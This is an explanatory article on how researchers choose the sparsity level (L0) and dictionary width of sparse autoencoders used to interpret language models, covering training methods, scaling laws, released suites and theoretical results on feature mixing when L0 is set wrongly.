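# Choosing the sparsity level and dictionary size of sparse autoencoders: is there a correct setting?

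## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which settings does it leave open?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a country or a part of speech, so that they can see which concepts the larger network represents at a given word. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces the technique to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and dates its use on networks with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

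Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to choose how many directions its dictionary holds and how many of them can be active at once, since the larger network does not supply either number. Training will run with almost any pair of values, but different pairs produce different dictionaries and so different descriptions of what the network represents. Researchers disagree about whether any pair is right.

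### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

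According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, and most directions do not line up with any single entry. A direction that the network itself uses to represent one concept is a feature. At the token "Canada", to take the example that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give in *Sparse but Wrong*, the activation might be a sum of the features "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In symbols,

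$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i ,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $m_i$ the strength with which it is present. For any one token nearly all the $m_i$ are zero. The hypothesis may not cover everything a network represents: Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves cite evidence that models arrange some concepts in circles, and they leave such cases out of their study.

A network with at most one feature per dimension could keep all its feature directions perpendicular, which would make the features easy to read off. Networks seem to use many more features than that. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, which causes interference. For example, a readout along "country" also picks up a little of every overlapping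 feature that is present.

Superposition works because features are rare. Suppose a network has one dimension and two features, and it writes the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the two seldom occur together, the sign usually shows which one is present. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both, and the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues report that every purely linear decoder, by contrast, leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

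The same rarity makes it possible to recover the features. This means estimating perhaps tens of thousands of unknown strengths from 768 numbers, which can't be done unless nearly all the strengths are zero. The trainer therefore has to assume sparsity, and the result can depend on how much sparsity they assume.

### What the autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

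$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ recentres the data around a learned average. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how far the recentred activation points in one direction, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. Each resulting number is the value of one hidden unit, called a latent. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the columns together are the dictionary. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by the latent's value.

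Training adjusts all these parameters to lower a loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p .$$

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, and its average over the data is the reconstruction error. The term $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalises latent activity, with a weight $\lambda_s$ that the trainer chooses. Some designs omit this term. The last term is meant to revive latents that have stopped firing.

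A latent is part of the autoencoder, and a feature is part of the network under study. The two may not match. Bricken and colleagues, like much of the early literature, used "feature" for both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the terms separate, because otherwise one cannot say that a latent might have the wrong direction.

The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. The nominal width can be misleading because some latents, called dead latents, never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in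 which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

### How a trainer sets the number of active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Every sparse autoencoder has an L0, but designs differ in how the trainer controls it.

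Bricken and colleagues use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalise the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 norm. The trainer chooses the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produced. Because the penalty grows with a latent's value, it also shrinks every active value, which makes reconstruction worse. For example, take a single latent with a decoder direction of length one, a correct value of 4, and $\lambda = 1$. Training minimises $(4-a)^2 + a$, and the minimum is at $a = 3.5$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also points out that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the output, so trainers usually hold the decoder directions at length one.

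JumpReLU, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives each latent its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its value. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent from the example above now keeps its value of 4, since switching it off would add 16 to the squared error and remove only 1 from the penalty. Keeping an isolated latent with value $z$ lowers the loss whenever $z^2 > \lambda$, so its best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The count of active latents has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method estimates the slope of the average loss from values close to the threshold.

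L0 is still set indirectly, because it depends on how many values in the data exceed the thresholds. To get JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) used penalty weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 respectively on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

TopK autoencoders remove the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses L0 directly. Gao and colleagues adopted this method for that direct control and because it avoids the shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries.

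BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose a dictionary has four latents, and the encoder gives 5, 3, 2 and 0.1 for one token and 4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for another. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps 5 and 3 for the first token and 4 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values, which gives the first token three latents and the second token one. Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token in a trained autoencoder ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

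Both methods are still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders. Better ways to control sparsity make it easier to reach a target L0, but they don't help in choosing the target.

### Why reconstruction and sparsity cannot choose

Imagine a language of three words and two features of strength 1, "country" and "starts with C", at right angles to each other. "France" has the first feature, "cat" has the second, and "Canada" has both. All three words are equally common. Some possible dictionaries are these:

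| Directions in the dictionary | Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "country" and "starts with C" | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| the same two, with only one allowed per word | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| one direction for each word | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction error alone rewards more active latents (the first row beats the second) and more latents (the third row beats the second). It never penalises either. Sparsity alone picks an L0 of 1, and the cheapest way to pay for that is a separate latent for every word. Adding the two demands together does not help with width: at any price $\lambda$ per active latent the first dictionary costs $1.33\lambda$ and the third costs $\lambda$, so the loss always prefers the dictionary that has memorised the vocabulary. Yet "Canada" in that dictionary has nothing in common with "France", and the two concepts that built the data appear nowhere as shared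 parts. (In the second row, blending the two directions would lower the error further, to about 0.13. This is a case of feature mixing, where one latent's direction contains parts of several features.)

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) observe in *Interpretability as Compression* that minimising L0 pushes the width up until only one latent is active per input. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$ reconstructs perfectly but is "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

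Real measurements also show no natural stopping point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Raising L0 to 128 lowers the error to 0.34, widening the dictionary to 16.8 million latents lowers it to 0.30, and doing both lowers it to 0.23. The formula holds only for small L0, because reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing errors across widths is unfair, since a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck.

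### What "correct" could mean

Some further criterion has to choose, and the proposals differ in what they take a correct setting to be.

One meaning of a correct setting is that it achieves recovery, so that training with it yields latents that match the network's own features. L0 then has a natural target, the true L0, which is the average number of features active per input in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build synthetic data with five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Because they know the features, they can build the ideal autoencoder by hand, using the features as its directions, and compare trained ones against it. Nobody has the list of features for a language model, and Shi and colleagues stress that researchers can only estimate them. Recovery also presupposes that there are features to recover. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks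 are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and stayed agnostic. Their best hint that networks are composed of features was that dictionaries from two separately trained models contained close counterparts, such as a pair of latents for Arabic script whose activity correlated at 0.91.

Ayonrinde and colleagues judge autoencoders by brevity instead. They treat an autoencoder as a way of transmitting activations, and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. This does not require knowing the true features, but they explicitly do not promise that the shortest description finds them. It also does not guarantee interpretable latents. A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues had tried a measure of total information and dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an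 L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better than sparser ones.

The last meaning is usefulness for a task. A common test is sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify a concept. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification problems and recorded, for each, the best result that any single latent achieved. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a benchmark of more than 100 such problems. The test takes little compute, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a network to have. They also found that a higher L0 made it harder to explain latents by simple token patterns, yet it improved the probing results and meant that removing one latent changed fewer of the model's output predictions, at least until L0 came close to the dimension of the activation. Someone who wants short explanations of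 latents would therefore pick a different L0 from someone who wants accurate probes, even when choosing from the same set of autoencoders.

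## How are the two settings usually chosen?

Most people who train sparse autoencoders choose L0 and dictionary size separately. For L0, they train at several values and compare the results on a plot of reconstruction error against L0. For dictionary size, they consider how many latents their computing budget can support. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI published formulas for this choice, called scaling laws, that predict the error from the size of a training run. Neither method requires an estimate of how many features the network has.

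### Reading a sparsity–reconstruction plot

Each trained autoencoder is one point on the plot. To draw a curve for a training method, researchers fix the dictionary size, train several autoencoders at different L0 values and join the points. The informal research notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include three such points. All three autoencoders have 131,072 latents and reconstruct the activations of one layer in a small four-layer language model. They differ only in the weight of the L1 penalty:

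| Penalty weight | L0 | Normalised reconstruction error | Share of the model's predictive performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

The last column measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

No row beats another, because every reduction in error requires more active latents. A new method that reached an error of 0.14 with 33 active latents would beat the middle row. If it made a similar improvement at every L0, its whole curve would lie below the old one, which researchers call a Pareto improvement. Gao and colleagues argued for TopK this way. With 32,768 latents, its curve lay below that of ReLU and about level with that of Gated autoencoders, an earlier design that also avoids shrinkage.

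People can therefore use the plot to rank methods, but not to choose between two points on the same curve. Those who rely on it treat every L0 as acceptable and leave the choice to the user. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that at some L0 values a wrong dictionary scores better on the plot than the correct one.

Both axes also need some care. L0 can change a lot while little else does. Anthropic saw cases where training twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% but changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%. On the vertical axis, many researchers add a measure of how much the reconstruction damages the language model's predictions, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. The usual baseline is the damage from setting the activation to zero, and by that comparison OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million latents preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and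 colleagues thought this figure was flattering and instead estimated that training a language model to predict as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place would take about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### Scaling laws and the computing budget

Anthropic's notes also describe a way to choose the width, meaning the number of latents. The team had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so it used the training loss as a stand-in, which was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. The compute for a run grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. The team trained autoencoders with many combinations of these two numbers and recorded which reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

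An invented example shows why minimizing loss under a fixed budget produces a definite width. If the loss is $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{T}$ for $n$ latents and $T$ training steps, and the budget allows $nT = 10{,}000$, the best choice is 100 latents and 100 steps, which gives a loss of 0.20. Using 25 latents and 400 steps, or 400 latents and 25 steps, gives 0.25. With the same data, raising the budget to 1,000,000 increases the best width to 1,000.

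The procedure doesn't choose L0. Losses computed with different penalty weights can't be compared, so Anthropic picked the weight that produced the most useful latents for later analysis. It also warned that the link between the loss and how useful the latents are is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale".

In May 2024 Anthropic used scaling laws for the autoencoders it trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026), a later edition of that study, reports dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the model's middle layer.

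OpenAI followed the same approach on GPT-4 and fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $L$ is the error, on the same scale as the GPT-4 figures given earlier, and $C$ is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. One ten-millionth of that compute gives an error of about 0.31, and a hundred times more gives about 0.24. Gao and colleagues nevertheless called the approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A language model exists to make predictions, so a lower prediction loss is the goal itself. An autoencoder exists for its latents, and errors at different widths are not fairly comparable.

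They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, however long that took. For GPT-4 the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. A dictionary ten times as wide then needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and if the cost per token grows in proportion to the width, about 45 times as much compute. The fit for these fully trained autoencoders, which is the formula behind the earlier GPT-4 figures, depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. With their constants put in and the terms regrouped, it reads

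$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The term on the left shrinks as the dictionary widens. At $k = 32$ the exponent of $n$ is about −0.16, so doubling the width reduces this term by about 11%. At $k = 128$ doubling the width reduces it by about 14%. The term on the right does not depend on width, so it sets a floor of about 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$.

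The formula has no minimum in either $n$ or $k$. The exponent of $n$ is negative for every $k$, so a wider dictionary always has a lower predicted error. Raising $k$ also lowers the predicted error for any dictionary of more than about 490 latents, which includes every dictionary discussed here. Within the range of small $k$ where the formula holds, the best predicted setting is therefore always the largest one that the trainer's budget allows.

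The floor is a level of error that the curve approaches but doesn't reach at any width, so it doesn't mark the point where the dictionary has found all the features. Gao and colleagues suggest that it reflects other structure in the activations, perhaps including noise that no dictionary of sparse directions models well. A sharp bend in the curve might show that the dictionary had run out of features to add, but the fitted curve is smooth. Even a bend would be hard to interpret, because extra latents can keep lowering the error by memorising frequent combinations of features, as in the three-word language above.

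### What recent suites train

Several laboratories now release trained sparse autoencoders so that others don't have to train their own. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite for its Gemma 3 models. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, released *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Alibaba, covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which have had extra training to follow requests. The table lists the settings these releases use for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

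| Suite | Dictionary sizes | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, every layer | 16k and 256k | 10 and 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues, four chosen layers per model | 16k, 64k, 256k and 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, standard models | 32k, 64k or 80k, depending on the model | 50 and 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, mixture-of-experts models | 32k | 50 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, mixture-of-experts models | 128k | 100 |
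| He and colleagues | 16k and 65k | 80 and 160 |

Google's suite uses JumpReLU autoencoders with a new penalty. It penalizes the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, rather than each active latent, so training raises L0 when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. That makes L0 about as easy to set as in TopK. McDougall and colleagues give no argument for the targets they chose, and they say that researchers have no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. Users choose from the grid of trained autoencoders. On the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends widths of 64k or 256k and an L0 between 30 and 60, but says the best L0 may vary with the use.

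For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 and a wider dictionary both improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent fires. Gao and colleagues had found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain, but they used a simpler test that looked for patterns of tokens. So whether a low L0 makes latents clearer depends partly on the test.

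For standard models, the Qwen Team makes the dictionary 16 times the dimension of the activation. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, it added dictionaries of 64 times the dimension to capture finer-grained structure. The factor of 16 is a convention. It gives the same 32k dictionary to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and to one with 35 billion, because both have activations of 2,048 numbers. Superposition gives reason to doubt this rule, because it lets the number of features exceed the dimension. Gao and colleagues also found that within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error at $k = 32$. For the mixture-of-experts models, the Qwen Team raised L0 along with the width, so a user who prefers the 128k dictionary can't tell which change made the difference.

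He et al. chose JumpReLU largely because it had worked for Google's earlier suite, and give no reason for their widths or L0 values. Their results are less regular than scaling laws suggest. On the outputs of attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, the 65k dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16k dictionary at the same L0. In one early layer it also reconstructed the activations poorly. They suspect feature splitting, where a general feature breaks into narrower latents, and feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over some of a general one's firing, but tested neither explanation. Difficulty training the larger dictionary, which they also mention for the early layer, would produce the same plot.

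All but the lowest of these L0 values fall between 50 and 160. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed public autoencoders and argue that most have too low an L0.

### How applied researchers pick a setting

Researchers who use autoencoders to study some other question usually train a few and choose one. For example, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK autoencoders with a range of settings on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. They found a strong trade-off between $k$ and reconstruction error. They noted that such measures do not directly assess whether the latents are interpretable, so they also looked for latents that matched known weather. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents with $k = 32$, one latent detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored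 0.01. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. This is good evidence that the dictionary is useful for finding cyclones, but it is little evidence about the other 4,095 latents.

Some researchers add a criterion that penalises width. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies sparse dictionaries to the matrix that turns a language model's final state into a score for each token. It reports reconstruction, agreement with the original model's predictions, and the share of latents that are dead or rarely active. At the larger of two sparsity budgets, doubling the width improved reconstruction and agreement but raised the share of rarely active latents, so choosing a width still requires a judgement about how many such latents to accept for a gain in accuracy.

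The result of comparing different designs may also depend on the L0 used. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight autoencoder designs on OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, whose activations have 512 dimensions. For each design, the researchers found the best configuration with 8,192 latents by averaging four scores, including how well the latents captured the state of the board. They then averaged the L0 of these eight configurations, which gave 219, and compared the designs at the nearest L0 available for each. This makes the comparison fairer, but 219 is a compromise among eight separate optima. It is also more than 40% of the activation dimension, a far higher ratio than in any of the released suites.

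An approach that takes less work is to pick one setting and check whether the conclusion holds at another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Google's suite to test whether descriptions of latents still hold when a text changes its language, script or wording. The main analysis uses 16k latents and a low L0. Script mattered most and meaning least, and this order stayed the same with a high L0. The results were also nearly identical in a dictionary 16 times as wide. These checks support the paper's conclusion about averages, but they don't show that the same latents appear in each dictionary.

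*Less is Enough* (2026), which uses autoencoders to generate diverse training data, includes a similar check. It varies the width from 16,384 to 131,072 latents with $k$ fixed at 20, then $k$ from 10 to 40 with the width fixed at 65,536. Changing one setting at a time can miss how the two interact. In OpenAI's formula, for instance, the gain from a wider dictionary grows with $k$, so a test of width at $k = 20$ can understate the benefit of extra latents at $k = 100$.

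## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents may fire?

In *Sparse but Wrong* (posted August 2025, published at ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on synthetic data that L0 affects the directions of an autoencoder's latents as well as how many it uses for each token. When L0 was too low, the latents blended features that tend to occur together, and when it was too high, some latents had directions that matched no single feature.

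### The synthetic data

Each synthetic activation is a sum of features that the researchers chose in advance, with directions that are perpendicular to each other and have length one. For every input, a random process picks which features are present, using a firing probability for each feature and a correlation matrix that makes some pairs occur together more often than chance and others less often. Each feature present gets a random strength around a set mean. According to the companion post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the larger of the two main models uses a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A feature in that model is almost always either absent or present at a strength near 1.

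Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on 15 million of these inputs, with one latent for each feature. They mostly used BatchTopK, which accepts a fractional L0 such as 1.8. They also built an ideal autoencoder by hand, which they call the ground-truth autoencoder. Its biases are zero, and they could measure its error at any L0.

### Too few active latents

The smaller model, described earlier, has five features, a true L0 of 2, and 20-dimensional activations. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. At an L0 of 2, the trained latents matched the five features.

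The researchers then trained at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the ground-truth autoencoder to rule out poor initialization as the cause of a bad result. Training moved the autoencoder away from the ground truth. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of the other three features in that group.

When the correlations were −0.4 instead, the same four latents gained a negative component of $f_0$. This could be a common problem in language models, because many pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter" only because the two topics rarely appear together.

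They also varied the set-up:

- Mixing grew as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction, and there was none at zero.
- Mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7 the latents were too distorted to compare with the features.
- When the features overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, training at an L0 of 1.9 gave the same pattern with more noise.

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions. The firing probability falls linearly from 0.345 for the most common feature to 0.05 for the rarest, and the features are randomly correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the stated probabilities add up to only about 9.9, so the process that creates the correlations probably raises the firing rates a little. They trained autoencoders at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11 the latents matched the features exactly. At 5 every latent contained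 parts of several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes similar results from an earlier model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. In that model, the feature $f_0$ is positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the autoencoder mixed $f_0$ into every other latent instead of giving it a latent of its own. At an L0 of 3, the latents for the ten or so most common features no longer corresponded to them at all.

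### Too many active latents

At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder for the 50-feature model also learned wrong directions, but many of its latents still matched a feature.

The post on the 20-feature model suggests that a high L0 does damage because it allows several different dictionaries to reconstruct the data perfectly. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for $f_1$ and one for $f_2$. If the $f_1$ latent pointed along $f_1 - 0.5f_2$ instead, an input that contains only $f_1$ could still be reconstructed exactly by adding half a unit of $f_2$ to the new latent, but this would take two active latents instead of one. The true L0 doesn't allow the extra latent, so the altered dictionary has a higher error. At a higher L0, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss doesn't favor the correct one.

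Setting L0 too low also damages different latents than setting it too high. In a run on the 20-feature model, the researchers lowered L0 gradually from 10 to 2. The latents for rare features were worse at the start, when L0 was too high. All the latents were correct when L0 reached 5, and below that the latents for common features began to break.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that too low an L0 is perhaps even worse than one that is too high. Their 50-feature results support this, but their 20-feature results are less clear. In the 20-feature model, most latents were completely broken at an L0 of 8, which is 60% above the true value of 5. The 50-feature autoencoder had a similar excess, with an L0 of 18 against a true value of 11, so how many latents a high L0 breaks seems to depend on the data. A firmer difference between too high and too low an L0 is that the right dictionary is still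 one of the best solutions above the true L0, while some wrong dictionary has a lower error below it.

### The right dictionary has the higher error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained and ground-truth autoencoders on 100,000 inputs from the 50-feature model, limiting both to an L0 of 5. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth autoencoder.

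A short calculation explains the figure of 4.88. With 5 latents for 11 features, the right dictionary leaves out 6 features on an average input, and BatchTopK leaves out the weakest ones. Given the strengths in the companion post, an omitted feature has a squared strength of about 0.8, so six of them give an error of about 4.8. This match also supports a true L0 of 11, since an L0 of 9.9 would give an error of only about 3.8.

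Part of the gap may come from the bias rather than from mixing. The ground-truth autoencoder has no bias, while a trained one can use its bias to add a little of each feature that it often leaves out. By a rough estimate, a suitable bias would lower the ground-truth error by 0.8, which would still leave most of the 2.15 difference to be explained by mixing.

The researchers repeated the comparison at many L0 values and plotted reconstruction error against sparsity. At every L0 below 11, the trained autoencoder had lower error than the ground truth, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents had almost no relation to the true features. People who judged training methods by this plot at a low L0 would therefore reject one that always found the true features. The plot also makes it hard to interpret the gains that researchers report for new designs, because a design may have lower error either by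 finding better directions or by mixing features more efficiently.

This objection matters to people who want to recover the network's features. The mixed dictionary is the better choice for someone who only wants the most accurate reconstruction from five active latents. The objection also applies only when L0 is set below its true value, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Why mixing lowers the error

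Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a theorem for the simplest case, with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Here both have strength 1 whenever they are present, to keep the algebra short. The autoencoder has two latents and can use only one per input. It uses the same directions to encode and decode, and has no bias. An input contains $f_1$ alone with probability $P_1$, $f_2$ alone with probability $P_2$, and both with probability $P_{12}$.

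Keep the second latent at $f_2$, and let the first be a blend:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the first latent is exactly $f_1$. The autoencoder uses the latent with the larger projection onto the input, and the error is the input's squared length minus the square of that projection. For inputs with $f_1$ alone the error is $(1-\alpha)^2/D$. For inputs with both features it is $2 - 1/D$, which simplifies to $(1-2\alpha)^2/D$. Inputs with $f_2$ alone have no error. The expected loss is therefore

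$$\frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{D} .$$

In the paper's example, $P_1$ and $P_{12}$ are both 0.4, and the remaining 20% of inputs contain neither feature. With the correct latent ($\alpha = 1$), inputs with $f_1$ alone have no error, but inputs with both features have an error of 1 because $f_2$ is missing, so the expected loss is 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the errors are about 0.308 and 0.077, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.154. The lowest loss that tilting the first latent can achieve is about 0.153, near $\alpha = 0.62$.

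The example is a little unusual because $f_2$ never occurs alone, so the second latent never fires. If that latent could move too, it could point along $f_1 + f_2$, and the loss would fall to zero with one latent for each kind of input. This is the same memorising as in the earlier three-word language. The dictionary would still be mixed, so the theorem's conclusion would hold.

Mixing doesn't depend on these particular probabilities. Suppose the first latent tilts slightly, to $f_1 + 0.1f_2$. The error rises by about 0.01 when $f_1$ is alone and falls by about 0.20 when both features are present. For a small tilt $\varepsilon$, the rise is about $\varepsilon^2$ and the fall is about $2\varepsilon$. Some tilt therefore lowers the loss if the two features ever occur together, although the best tilt is tiny if they rarely do.

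### The general theorem and plain TopK

The researchers extend this argument to any number of features and any number $K$ of active latents. They start from the correct dictionary and tilt only the latent for feature $i$ towards feature $j$. The important inputs are those where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the $K$ active latents. Call this event $A$. For these inputs the error in the plane of the two features is

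$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $-2m_im_j$. If latent $j$ also fires, or feature $j$ is absent, the error grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so its slope at zero is zero. If latent $i$ does not fire, the tilt changes nothing. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] .$$

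Both strengths are positive, so this slope is negative whenever event $A$ can happen. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

Event $A$ can happen whenever some input has more than $K$ active features, even if the average input has fewer. The theorem's condition therefore differs from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's description of it as a result about L0 values below the true L0. For example, suppose $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone and both together each occur with probability 0.1. The true L0 is 0.4, so $K = 1$ is above it, but the tilt still lowers the loss because a tenth of the inputs contain both features.

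Plain TopK gives every input exactly $K$ latents, so it may have no correct setting when the number of features varies a lot between inputs. If the five features of the smaller model fired independently, with a true L0 of 2, about 32% of inputs would contain three or more of them, so a TopK autoencoder with $K = 2$ would still mix features. Only $K = 5$ would completely remove the pressure to mix them, but then 99% of inputs would have spare latents, which allows degenerate dictionaries.

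BatchTopK mostly avoids this problem because, as *Priors in Time* (2025) notes, its limit applies to the whole batch rather than to each input. In the five-feature model, a batch of 500 inputs contains about 1,000 active features, and a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 can activate 1,000 latents. An input with four features can use four latents because other inputs need one or none. The number of active features varies by chance, so some batches have more than 1,000. With independent features, this would leave about 1% of active features without a latent on average, so only a little pressure remains.

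Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They expect their BatchTopK results to apply to it because the designs are so similar, but the theorem suggests that plain TopK would do worse. The difference could be large in language models, because the number of active latents per token varied widely in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoders.

### Where the proof and the experiments disagree

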